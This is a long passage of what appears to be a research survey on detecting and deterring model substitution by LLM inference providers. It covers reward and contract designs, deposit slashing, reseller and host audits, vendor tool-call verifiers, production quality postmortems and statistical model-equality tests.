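
### Rewards that subtract the provider's cost

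DGrid AI changed the rule so that it also takes cost into account. The version in *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* is

$$R = a\,Q - b\,C$$

where $Q$ is the consensus score and $C$ is the model's average response time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. In January 2026, Tian and colleagues added a penalty for quality below a minimum and a bonus for answers that are both good and fast. According to *PoQ-Judge*, the aim is to give cheaper nodes an appropriate incentive when their quality is comparable.

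Subtracting computing cost from a provider's reward makes sense for a network designed to produce good answers at low cost, whichever model writes them, but it works against a customer who ordered a particular model. The provider already pays for its own computing, which gives it a reason to prefer a cheap model, and subtracting the cost again strengthens that preference. If the network measures response times on live traffic, a provider that secretly switches to a faster model saves money and also gets a higher reward for speed.

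DGrid AI's simulations instead gave each model a fixed cost, measured in advance. A live network that looked up this cost by the model's advertised name would subtract the same amount whichever model ran, so the cost term would not deter a swap. Providers who reported their own costs could understate them, so *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* suggests random audits.

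The January results show that a much worse model can earn almost as much reward. Llama-3.2-3B had an average F1 quality score of 0.541 and earned an average reward of 0.682, while TinyLlama, the fastest of the five models, scored 0.205 and earned 0.630. With live cost measurement, a provider that sold Llama but ran TinyLlama would deliver 62% less quality for 8% less reward. The swap would be profitable if it cut the provider's costs by more than 8% of what it would have earned by running Llama. A provider that sold the larger Phi-3-mini but ran TinyLlama would even increase its reward, from 0.340 to 0.630.

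The reward depends on the assessors' scores, not on F1, so part of the problem may be that the scorers overrated TinyLlama. But the cost term matters too. In the December test, TinyLlama was slower than Llama-3.2-3B (1.47 seconds per answer against 1.08) and received a lower reward (0.426 against 0.623). Whether the cost term discourages or encourages this substitution therefore depends on how fast each model runs on the hardware used.

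### What overlapping scores cost

Economists have a general theory of how to pay for work that the customer cannot observe. Its central idea, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), is that payment has to depend on the outcome instead of the action, because the customer sees only the outcome, which is uncertain. Saig and colleagues applied this to language models in 2024 and worked out how large the payments must be.

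The answer depends on how much the two models' scores overlap. If the claimed model gets score $j$ with probability $P_H(j)$ and the substitute gets it with probability $P_L(j)$, the total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|P_H(j) - P_L(j)\right|$$

It is 0 if the two models' scores have the same distribution and 1 if the models have no scores in common. For a pass/fail test, it is the difference between their pass rates.

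Suppose the network can pay anything from zero to a maximum of $B$ for an answer. The best it can do is pay $B$ for every score that the claimed model is more likely to get and nothing for the rest. This separates the two models' average pay by $B \times \mathrm{TV}$, and no other rule with the same maximum separates them further. The smallest sufficient maximum, which Saig and colleagues call the budget, is therefore

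$$B = \frac{c_H - c_L}{\mathrm{TV}}$$

For example, suppose the claimed model passes 80% of the time, the substitute passes 60% of the time, and the swap saves one cent per answer. If the network pays five cents for each pass, the claimed model earns four cents per answer on average and the substitute earns three, so the lost cent cancels the saving. A slightly higher payment makes running the claimed model more profitable.

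This payment rule is a hypothesis test whose result determines the payment. If the test accepts every answer that passes, it wrongly accepts 60% of the substitute's answers and wrongly rejects 20% of the claimed model's. The total variation distance is 1 minus the smallest possible sum of these error rates, here $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Such a test is too weak to justify accusing a provider of fraud, but it can still deter fraud if enough money depends on the result.

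With normally distributed scores of equal variance, whose means lie $d$ standard deviations apart,

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\,\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. GPT-4 and Mixtral are about 0.69 standard deviations apart on PQML's cross-encoder, which gives a distance of 0.27. If the network scores and pays for one answer at a time, the maximum payment has to be 3.7 times the cost difference. GPT-4 clears the threshold 63% of the time, so an honest provider earns about 2.3 times the cost difference on average.

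Averaging the scores of a batch reduces the overlap. The table gives the maximum payment as a multiple of the cost difference for the whole batch, with GPT-4 as the claimed model and the same simplifying assumptions.

| Substitute | One answer | Batch of 25 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.7 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 24 | 12 |

When two models have similar scores, halving the gap between them roughly doubles the payment needed to make substitution unprofitable, but quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Payment rules therefore work better than detection for similar models. Like detection, though, they fail if the substitute's scores have exactly the same distribution as the claimed model's, however large the payment.

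### Partial substitution within a batch

The batch figures assume that the provider swaps all the answers or none, but a provider that swaps only some can still profit. In the Mixtral example, the network pays if the average of 25 scores is above the midpoint between the two models' average scores. Swapping 5 of the 25 answers saves 20% of what swapping the whole batch would save. The average usually stays above the midpoint, so the provider's expected loss of pay is only about 12% of the full-batch saving.

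If the network raises the threshold to one standard error below GPT-4's average and pays 1.2 times the batch's cost difference, no fixed number of swaps is profitable. But honest batches then miss the threshold 16% of the time instead of 4%.

This still doesn't stop a provider that scores its own answers as it goes. The provider can run PQML's public scorer on its first 20 answers, see that the batch is well above the threshold, and use Mixtral for the last five. Paying for each answer separately removes this opportunity, which may justify its higher price.

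### Early experiments with contracts

Saig and colleagues computed contracts from benchmark results for models that are now several generations old. No one signed the contracts or responded to them as a provider, so the experiments show what the payments would have been but don't test whether they would have worked.

The first set used CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the customer wanted the largest. The necessary payments were higher on MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' programming problems, than on the harder HumanEval. The models' pass rates were closer together on the easy problems, so a pass was weaker evidence that the large model had been used.

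A customer rarely knows what the provider's computing costs, so Saig and colleagues also designed contracts that need only an upper limit on the cost difference. These contracts cost about 15% more on both tests. The theory also covers several possible substitutes, in which case the budget depends on the mixture of them that best imitates the claimed model.

In the second set, GPT-4 had scored answers by three Llama 2 chat models to the 80 conversations in MT-Bench. The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for scores in between, and extra for the highest. It paid at most $6.63 per million tokens and $5.48 on average. A contract designed to minimise average pay averaged $4.82, but it paid only for top scores and its maximum was $12.20. A risk-averse provider might well refuse it. The dollar amounts come from rough estimates of electricity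 use, so the comparison between contracts is more reliable than the amounts themselves.

These contracts are simple when a higher score is always stronger evidence of the more expensive model, because the network can set one threshold and pay for every answer that scores above it. Real scorers do not always meet this condition. For example, PQML's cross-encoder scored Mistral 7B above Mixtral.

The provider may also keep the promised model but reduce its effort, for instance by cutting the computation a reasoning model does before it answers. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats both the model and the effort as the provider's hidden choices. It assumes that each addition of computation improves quality less than the one before. If so, a provider can save money by leaving out the last part of the computation and lose very little in score.

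### Paying for a second evaluation only when needed

A more accurate evaluation reduces the overlap between the models' scores, which lowers the necessary payments, but the evaluation itself costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the customer first make a cheap, crude check and then decide, according to a policy fixed in advance, whether to buy a better evaluation.

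The test used AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts and compares each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The crude check was whether the answer exceeded 250 characters, and the second evaluation compared the answer with the reference, at the price of human annotation. The best contract used the second evaluation only for short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer that beat the reference, nothing for one that lost, and $0.03 for any long answer.

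The contract reserved the large payment for short answers because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so brevity was weak evidence of the better model. The contract made GPT-4o the most profitable choice and left the customer with a net benefit of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without a second stage. The benefit depends on an assumed value of $2 for an answer that beats the reference.

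The customer might save even more by inspecting at random. Instead of inspecting every short answer and paying $0.47 for a good one, it could inspect one in a hundred and pay $47 for each good one it finds. The provider's average pay would be the same, and the cost of inspection would fall by 99%. In theory, the customer could go on to inspect one in a million, and so on without limit, so no best contract exists. To rule this out, Saig and colleagues consider contracts in which inspection can only lower the payment, and others in which the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate. A best contract exists in both cases.

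Their software example also shows that which answers the customer should inspect depends on the price of inspection. The customer first checked the provider's work on two bug reports and could then check eight more. When further checks were cheap, the best policy was to make them if the first two checks had found successes. At higher prices, it was to make them if the first two had found failures, and at still higher prices, to make none. Finding the best policy can be computationally intractable when there are many models and the two evaluations are related in complicated ways, but is easy when there are only a few models or the evaluations are independent.

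### Customers who can leave at any time

All these contracts assume that the customer and provider agree in advance how long the work will last, but most customers of AI services can stop whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can undo a contract's incentives.

The figures come from a public leaderboard of software-repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 61% of 50 tasks for $27.03, or about $0.54 per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and cheaper model, completed 50% for $8.05, or about $0.16 per task.

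If the number of tasks is fixed, the network can deter the swap by paying for each success. The costs differ by $0.38 per task and the success rates by 0.11, so the network has to pay $3.45 per success. An honest provider then receives $2.11 per task on average, about 3.9 times its cost.

A customer who needs only one proof or one repaired program might leave after the first success. The provider then receives a single payment whichever model it runs, but it can expect to spend $0.89 to get that success with Opus and $0.32 with Sonnet. Sonnet is therefore more profitable no matter how large the payment is. For this customer, pay per success removes the incentive to substitute only if Opus's advantage in success rate is at least as large as its ratio of cost per attempt. Here Opus succeeds 1.22 times as often as Sonnet but costs 3.36 times as much per attempt.

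For a fixed number of pass/fail tasks, the contract with the lowest average pay makes one large payment if every task succeeds and pays nothing otherwise. This contract doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failure, because one task has always failed by then. The provider is never paid, so it might as well run the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues replace both contracts with one based on a likelihood ratio. After $t$ tasks with results $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the customer computes

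$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P_L(s_i)}{P_H(s_i)}$$

In the leaderboard example, each success multiplies $M$ by $0.50/0.61 = 0.82$ and each failure multiplies it by $0.50/0.39 = 1.28$. When the customer leaves, the provider earns a fixed sum if $M$ is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. The provider therefore has to succeed on at least 55.6% of the tasks to be paid, a threshold between the two models' success rates.

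The fixed sum must be large enough for every way the contract allows the customer to leave. For each one, Velasevic and colleagues divide the expected cost difference by the total variation distance between the results the customer would see, then take the largest ratio. They prove that any contract that deters the swap regardless of when the customer leaves must have a maximum payment at least this large.

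However, a contract with a low maximum payment can still be expensive and unfair. If the contract can run for up to 25 of these tasks, the sum must be at least $22, and a customer who leaves after one success owes all of it for a task that cost the provider $0.54. An honest provider fails the first task 39% of the time, and a customer who leaves at that point owes nothing.

A more lenient threshold protects an honest provider. If the customer refuses to pay only when $M$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$, an honest provider loses its payment with probability at most $\epsilon$, however the customer decides when to leave. This guarantee also makes $M$ suitable for a network that retests a provider after every answer. But the substitute also passes more often, so the payment has to rise.

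A second version resembles a bet and does not require the auditor to know how either model's scores are distributed. The provider promises an average score of $s_0$. The auditor starts with a total of $E = 1$, chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each score $s$ arrives, and then updates the total:

$$E \leftarrow E\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(s_0 - s)\bigr)$$

The total rises when a score is below the promise and falls when a score is above it. If the provider keeps its promise, the total does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon$. With a promise of 0.61 and a stake of 0.46, the updates are the same as in the likelihood-ratio version. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ten failures in a row would be enough to justify refusing payment.

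The betting version simplifies only the decision of whether to pay. Setting the payment amount still requires knowing both models' score distributions and costs.

### Deposits in place of high pay

Under Saig and colleagues' contracts, the provider is never charged for a bad answer, so the whole incentive has to come from bonuses. If the network holds a deposit, part of the incentive can come from fines. In the leaderboard example, a success has to leave the provider $3.45 better off than a failure, so the network could pay $1.89 for a success and take $1.56 for a failure. An honest provider would then earn $0.54 per task on average, just enough to cover its cost, instead of $2.11 with bonuses alone. But it would pay a fine on 39% of its tasks, and a small provider could run out of money during a bad week.

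Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found a weakness in deposits that shrink. They studied networks that rerun a random share of queries and take part of the provider's deposit when the results differ. These networks usually require that

$$a f S \ge c_H - c_L$$

where $a$ is the share of queries they rerun, $f$ is the fraction of the deposit they take, and $S$ is the deposit. At $a = 0.01$ and $f = 0.2$, the deposit must be at least 500 times the saving on one query.

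The condition holds when the provider first cheats, but each fine reduces the deposit and therefore the next fine, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Three fines of 20% leave 51% of the deposit. Shang and colleagues estimated that cheating would raise profits by 1.5% to 8% in three existing designs, all of which satisfy the usual condition.

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence closes this gap. That is reasonable if the evidence is nearly certain, as it can be when a checker reruns the query. A low quality score is much weaker evidence, since honest providers get low scores too. A PoQ network would do better to deduct small fines and require the provider to restore its deposit before accepting more work.

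### Competition for future queries

A customer can also reward good service with more queries. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for a customer with many queries and several providers that charge by the token. The customer tries each provider, chooses the best, and tells it how valuable the runner-up's service was. The chosen provider keeps the work as long as the value of its own service, minus the price, stays close to that level.

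A provider near the end of the work has little future business to lose. The scheme therefore ends with a set of queries that the customer does not check, on which providers may run the cheapest possible model and pad the answers. The prospect of this profit gives them a reason to work honestly on the earlier queries, which make up most of the work.

Cao and colleagues prove that no scheme in their model can guarantee the customer the full value of the best provider's honest service. The chosen provider only has to match the runner-up, so it can lower its quality to that level. Competition gives little protection if all the providers are poor or only one offers the model the customer wants.

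### When the incentives fail

Performance contracts need a customer who can set the terms. Velasevic and colleagues assume the customer has this power, but a hospital that buys from a large model company normally accepts the posted price per token. PoQ networks can impose such terms more easily because the protocol sets everyone's pay. But a provider with an excellent model may choose to sell it elsewhere at a flat rate rather than risk losing pay for honest answers.

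The contracts also require accurate score distributions, because small errors can greatly change the payment needed to deter a swap. The leaderboard's success rates come from only 50 tasks, so the difference of 0.11 between the two models has a margin of error of about 0.19 if their results are independent. If the true difference were 0.05, pay per success would have to average 8.6 times the honest cost instead of 3.9. If it were zero, no payment would deter the swap. The distributions also change whenever customers ask different questions or the provider gains access to a better cheap model.

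Larger payments make dishonest assessors more dangerous. With one-answer payments and Mixtral as the substitute, the provider gains 3.7 times the cost difference if its score moves over the threshold, and it can offer the assessors any part of that gain as a bribe. Less accurate quality measures need larger payments, so they leave more money for bribes.

The theory treats a model's scores as fixed, but a provider can select or train for high scores. If picking the best of several drafts lifted Mixtral's average above GPT-4's, a provider paid for scoring above a threshold between the two models' original averages would be paid more often for using Mixtral than for using GPT-4. Raising the payment would then make the substitution more profitable.

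## What quality tests found when models were swapped or degraded

Tests of real models largely agree with the calculations. Quality scores on a few dozen answers were enough to detect large losses in quality, but small losses could not be distinguished from noise. The scores were much less useful for identifying the cause of a loss, because faulty software and wrong settings can lower them as much as a cheaper model does.

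### Tests with known models

Cai and colleagues compared full-precision models with their 8-bit copies on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The copies' scores were too close to the originals' to reliably tell the two apart.

The size of the tests explains much of this. If a model answers 45% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, its score on a single run has a standard error of 3.5 points. If an 8-bit copy scores one point lower, detecting the difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes about 30,000 answers from each version, or more than 150 runs of the whole test. GSM8K has more questions, but strong models get nearly all of them right, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

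Benchmarks can expose a much weaker model if the questions are hard enough. Zhang and colleagues audited resellers for *Real Money, Fake Models*, and one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. So they ran Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the official GPT-4o-mini. In three runs of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o-mini got 44.6% right and Qwen got 42.9%, a difference of ten answers in almost 600. In three runs of AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, GPT-4o-mini got 13 of 90 answers right and Qwen got 3.

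The question format may contribute to this. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses still gets about a quarter right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right.

Cai and colleagues also point out that providers may not disclose the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, so an honest provider's scores may differ from the checker's reference scores. Good scores on these four tests are also weak evidence that a provider is honest, because a dishonest one can use the genuine model only for well-known benchmark questions.

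### Resellers of well-known models

The main part of the reseller audit tested what customers were actually buying in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompts to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, through both the official services and three resellers, and ran each benchmark three times.

The largest drop was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the official service scored 83.8% and the three resellers about 37%. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points below the official service. Yet the model passed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to chosen questions with those of known models, at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the genuine model but cut the reasoning it does before answering. The resellers' losses on MedQA were within 0.7 points of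 each other, so they probably had a common cause, which may or may not have been the cut in reasoning.

On AIME, one reseller's Gemini-2.5-pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 40 and 39 points below the official versions, apparently for different reasons. The fingerprint test identified the Gemini model as genuine and the DeepSeek model as DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first. The scores alone could not have shown which model had been substituted.

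But the score did show a problem with Gemini-2.5-pro that the identity checks missed. Besides the fingerprint test, Zhang and colleagues statistically compared the reseller's AIME answers with the official ones and found no significant difference.

GPT-5 had the opposite result at two resellers. The fingerprint test matched the model they sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but the resold model scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model that small should do far worse than GPT-5. Either the fingerprint test was wrong, or the resellers used the small model for only some of the queries.

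Across all 24 endpoints, failing a fingerprint test did not predict a larger loss of accuracy. The estimated effect was 0.2 points with a standard error of more than 7, so the sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, the estimate rose to 7.7 points and was borderline statistically significant.

### The same open model on different hosts

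Open models allow a cleaner comparison. For the first version of its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights at the developer's recommended precision, then gave its own copy and each commercial host the same three tests: 500 tool-use tasks run three times, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run ten times. Each host supplied 4,250 answers in total.

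For GLM-5.2, the main problem was a limit on output length. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and some hosts cut it off too early. The hosts with the tightest limits scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. A short factual question would not have revealed this, since the model would have finished well within the limit.

Hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, differed most in tool use. Some scored 22% on tool-use tasks, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts format and read the model's requests to other software differently. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same requested setting. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

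By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts, whose overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 104% of the reference. Ten scored 97% or more. Google Vertex scored lowest, at 78%, followed by Together AI at 81%. Higher prices did not reliably mean better answers. CoreWeave, the cheapest host at 7 cents per task, matched the reference, while Cerebras charged 76 cents and reached 92%, though it was by far the fastest.

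A host's accuracy can change a lot over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described an early comparison of gpt-oss-120b in which hosts' scores varied most on AIME, which was run 32 times on each host. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reported that Amazon Bedrock was about 10% behind the leader on AIME and 6.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, although higher scores appeared later. In the 2026 list, Bedrock has the highest accuracy of all 15 hosts.

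Hosts with equal scores may still run the model differently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports an identity test that flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and attributes this to differences in precision and low-level software.

### Tool calls on Kimi models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI releases its Kimi models openly, so other companies can host them. It received complaints that some hosts' versions handled tool calls badly. A tool call is a structured request from the model to other software, for example to search the web. To check the hosts, Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each of them and to Moonshot's official service.

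The first check is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official model. The verifier measures this with an F1 score that counts matching decisions to call a tool, rather than matching words. The second is whether the calls are validly formatted.

Even the official service's outputs do not fully match across repeated runs. Its F1 score averaged 84% for Kimi K2-0905 and 76% for the reasoning model K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepted hosts that scored above 80% and 73%, respectively.

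In November 2025, two hosts of each model scored below that model's threshold. For K2-0905, Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. For K2 Thinking, NovitaAI scored 72.2%, less than a point below the threshold, and Chutes scored 68.1%. The Chutes version made a tool call on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service.

The format check flagged different hosts from the first check. Groq's calls were all valid, even though it had failed the first check. But six other deployments of K2-0905 that passed the first check produced valid calls only 72 to 76% of the time. Their similar results suggest that all six lacked the same piece of software. Moonshot advises hosts to add guided encoding, which prevents the model from writing a call in an invalid format.

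vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes in one of those six cases. vLLM is open-source software that many hosts use to run models. In its first test with K2-0905, the model made only 218 successful tool calls, while Moonshot's service made 1,286. A customer could easily have concluded that the host was running a much smaller model, but the weights were genuine.

The biggest fault was in the template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template adds a marker for the start of the model's turn only when instructed to. vLLM dropped that instruction for security reasons, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into stray characters in the prompt and rejected some valid calls because their labels had an unexpected form.

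After repairs to the template, successful calls rose to 1,007 and the F1 score reached 83.6%, almost the same as the official service's agreement with itself. Nearly a quarter of the calls were still invalid, partly because the model sometimes called tools not offered in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with an extra component that vLLM lacked. The remaining gap therefore came from differences between two services running the same model.

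Moonshot AI later replaced this test with a broader one. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about came from wrong sampling settings, including temperature. Before measuring quality, the new verifier checks that the host enforces the right settings. This addresses the problem of undisclosed temperature that Cai and colleagues raised, but only for hosts that cooperate.

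The new verifier also tests images, coding, tool calls and long outputs. It uses AIME to test long outputs, because they reveal memory faults and quantisation damage that short benchmarks miss. A small error in one token may not matter in a one-line answer, but errors have more chances to occur and affect later steps in a long chain of reasoning.

Moonshot published only half of the original 4,000 requests. This makes it harder for a host to recognise the test and treat it differently, though a host could still log the unpublished requests when the verifier sends them.

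### Faults that users noticed first

Companies that run their own models also degrade the output by accident, and users sometimes notice before the companies' tests detect the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a decline in quality in August and September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults.

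The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second sometimes made the model produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip. It could exclude the most probable next token, and the same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

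The first fault was in effect accidental dilution, since only some requests were misrouted. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passed 60% of a test and every answer to a misrouted request failed. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the pass rate would fall by half a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 130,000 answers. If 16% were misrouted, it would take about 330.

Some users had much clearer evidence of the fault than the average score gave. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so those users could get one bad answer after another while everyone else saw normal performance. A checker that grouped scores by conversation or by server would have had a better chance of finding the fault than one that averaged all scores.

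Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It noted that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. It said it would introduce more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Users were nevertheless ahead of the tests again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes that decline to three changes in its coding product, Claude Code, and related products:

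- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new system prompt told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

The model and its weights stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. A test made of single questions could not have triggered the second fault, which appeared only when someone returned to an old session. The system prompt had passed several weeks of testing before release, but a broader set of evaluations later showed that it caused a 3% drop on one test.

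These faults did not affect Anthropic's API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model. A checker that tested the API would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Some independent trackers test the finished product. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown ran coding tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark every day with Claude Code and OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, and plotted each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval.

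Coding tasks are expensive to run, so trackers run few each day and their daily results are noisy. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the product passes 60% of them, the 90% confidence interval is about 11 points either way. Pooling a week's results narrows it to about 4 points. If Anthropic's 3% drop means three percentage points at a similar pass rate, detecting it takes about 3,300 runs before the change and 3,300 after, unless the tracker repeats the same tasks and compares them in pairs. At 50 runs a day, that would take more than two months on each side of the change, but Anthropic withdrew the prompt after four days.

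### Which drops were large enough to see

The table uses the same sample-size formula for the losses in these tests. The formula assumes that answers are independent, so tests that repeat a few questions many times would need somewhat more answers.

| Model and test | Official or reference score | Observed score | Answers needed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash from resellers, medical questions | 83.8% | 37% | 10 | Unknown, but the fingerprint matched |
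| Kimi K2 on vLLM, requests with a successful tool call | 32% | 5% | 23 | Faulty prompt template |
| GPT-4o-mini replaced by Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 14.4% | 3.3% | 80 | Smaller model |
| gpt-oss-120b on the weakest hosts, tool use | 37% | 22% | 110 | Handling of tool calls |
| GPT-4o-mini replaced by Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 44.6% | 42.9% | 10,800 | Smaller model |

About a hundred answers were enough for the first four cases. The table's only confirmed swap to a smaller model, which Zhang and colleagues made themselves, caused a fairly clear drop on one test and an almost invisible one on another. The two largest drops came from a model whose fingerprint matched and from genuine weights run in faulty software, so a network that treated the lowest scores as proof of substitution would accuse the wrong providers.

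Measurements other than the overall score can help narrow down the cause of a low score. Artificial Analysis found that hosts scoring below the reference generally produced fewer tokens per task, and the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many as the reference. This suggests output limits or reduced reasoning, although a different model might also write less. On Kimi models, scoring the decision to call a tool separately from the format of the call distinguished hosts that might have looked alike on a single average.

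Hard mathematics, long outputs and tool use usually revealed swapped or degraded models better than short questions did, but the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash had its largest reported losses on multiple-choice questions in medicine and law. A mathematics-only test might have underestimated the drop in quality for a hospital, so the test should include the kind of work the customer needs.

Thorough tests also take far more computation than PoQ's small scorers. Moonshot's full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. For the verifiers and cross-host comparisons, the checker chose the questions and had an answer key or a trusted service to compare against, whereas PoQ has to score answers to whatever customers ask.

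## What a quality score cannot certify, and what direct evidence adds

Even a perfectly accurate quality score would not identify the model. If two models' answers have the same distribution of scores, the scores cannot distinguish them, however many are collected and however different the texts are. For example, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy of the same model had similar accuracy on a programming test, but Perplexity's wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit copy wrote strings of exclamation marks.

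A bad score does not show that the provider cheated, either. The genuine Kimi weights scored very badly on vLLM because of a faulty prompt template.

### What a customer can lose at equal quality

Two models with the same average can differ on rare queries. Suppose the hospital's claimed model and a substitute both produce acceptable summaries about 80% of the time, but the substitute misses a dangerous drug interaction in one extra summary per thousand. Its pass rate is 0.1 percentage points lower, and detecting that difference takes about two million answers, even though the hospital would care far more about the missed interaction than about the average.

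Safety tests apply to the model the developer tested. Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation or further training can affect a model's safety or introduce biases, and an ordinary quality score may not detect either. Researchers also need to know which model they studied. Gao and colleagues point out that HELM, a widely used benchmark, evaluates models through outside services, so an undisclosed swap would cause it to report one model's results under another's name.

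A customer may also have agreed on who can handle its data. If the hospital's contract names one company to process patients' notes and a relay forwards the notes to another, the relay breaks the contract however good the summary is.

Not every customer has these complaints. A service could promise "the cheapest model that scores at least 8" without naming a model. If it keeps that promise, it wrongs nobody by using an equally good cheaper model, and paying by score works well. I expect many everyday uses of language models fit this description, although the score still has to cover everything the customer cares about, including rare errors. But the hospital ordered a particular model and paid that model's price, so a swap overcharges it even if it never receives a worse summary.

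### Comparing the text itself

Gao and colleagues' model equality testing compares a service's answers with those of a reference model. In their main experiments, the checker used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each from both sources. It measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they had the same token. It then computed a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

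$$\text{MMD} = S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}$$

$S_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two of the reference model's answers, $S_{QQ}$ is the same average for the service's answers, and $S_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between one answer from each. If the service runs the reference model, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is close to zero.

For example, suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. The claimed model gives A 70% of the time and the substitute gives it 50% of the time. Every answer gets the same quality score, but two answers from the claimed model match 58% of the time, while two from the substitute, or one from each model, match 50% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

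To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the checker can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new groups and recompute the distance each time. The service fails at the 5% level if its real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

With 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes that included 8-bit copies, 4-bit copies and watermarks. A quality test would need about 30,000 answers to detect an 8-bit copy that scored one point lower on GPQA Diamond. The first test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. This weakness matters because a smaller version of the same model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

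Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of the official weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Unusual settings can also change the text, so this does not prove that Perplexity ran another model. The provider Together passed every test, although it said it used quantisation. It was one of only two providers that had disclosed changes affecting the answers.

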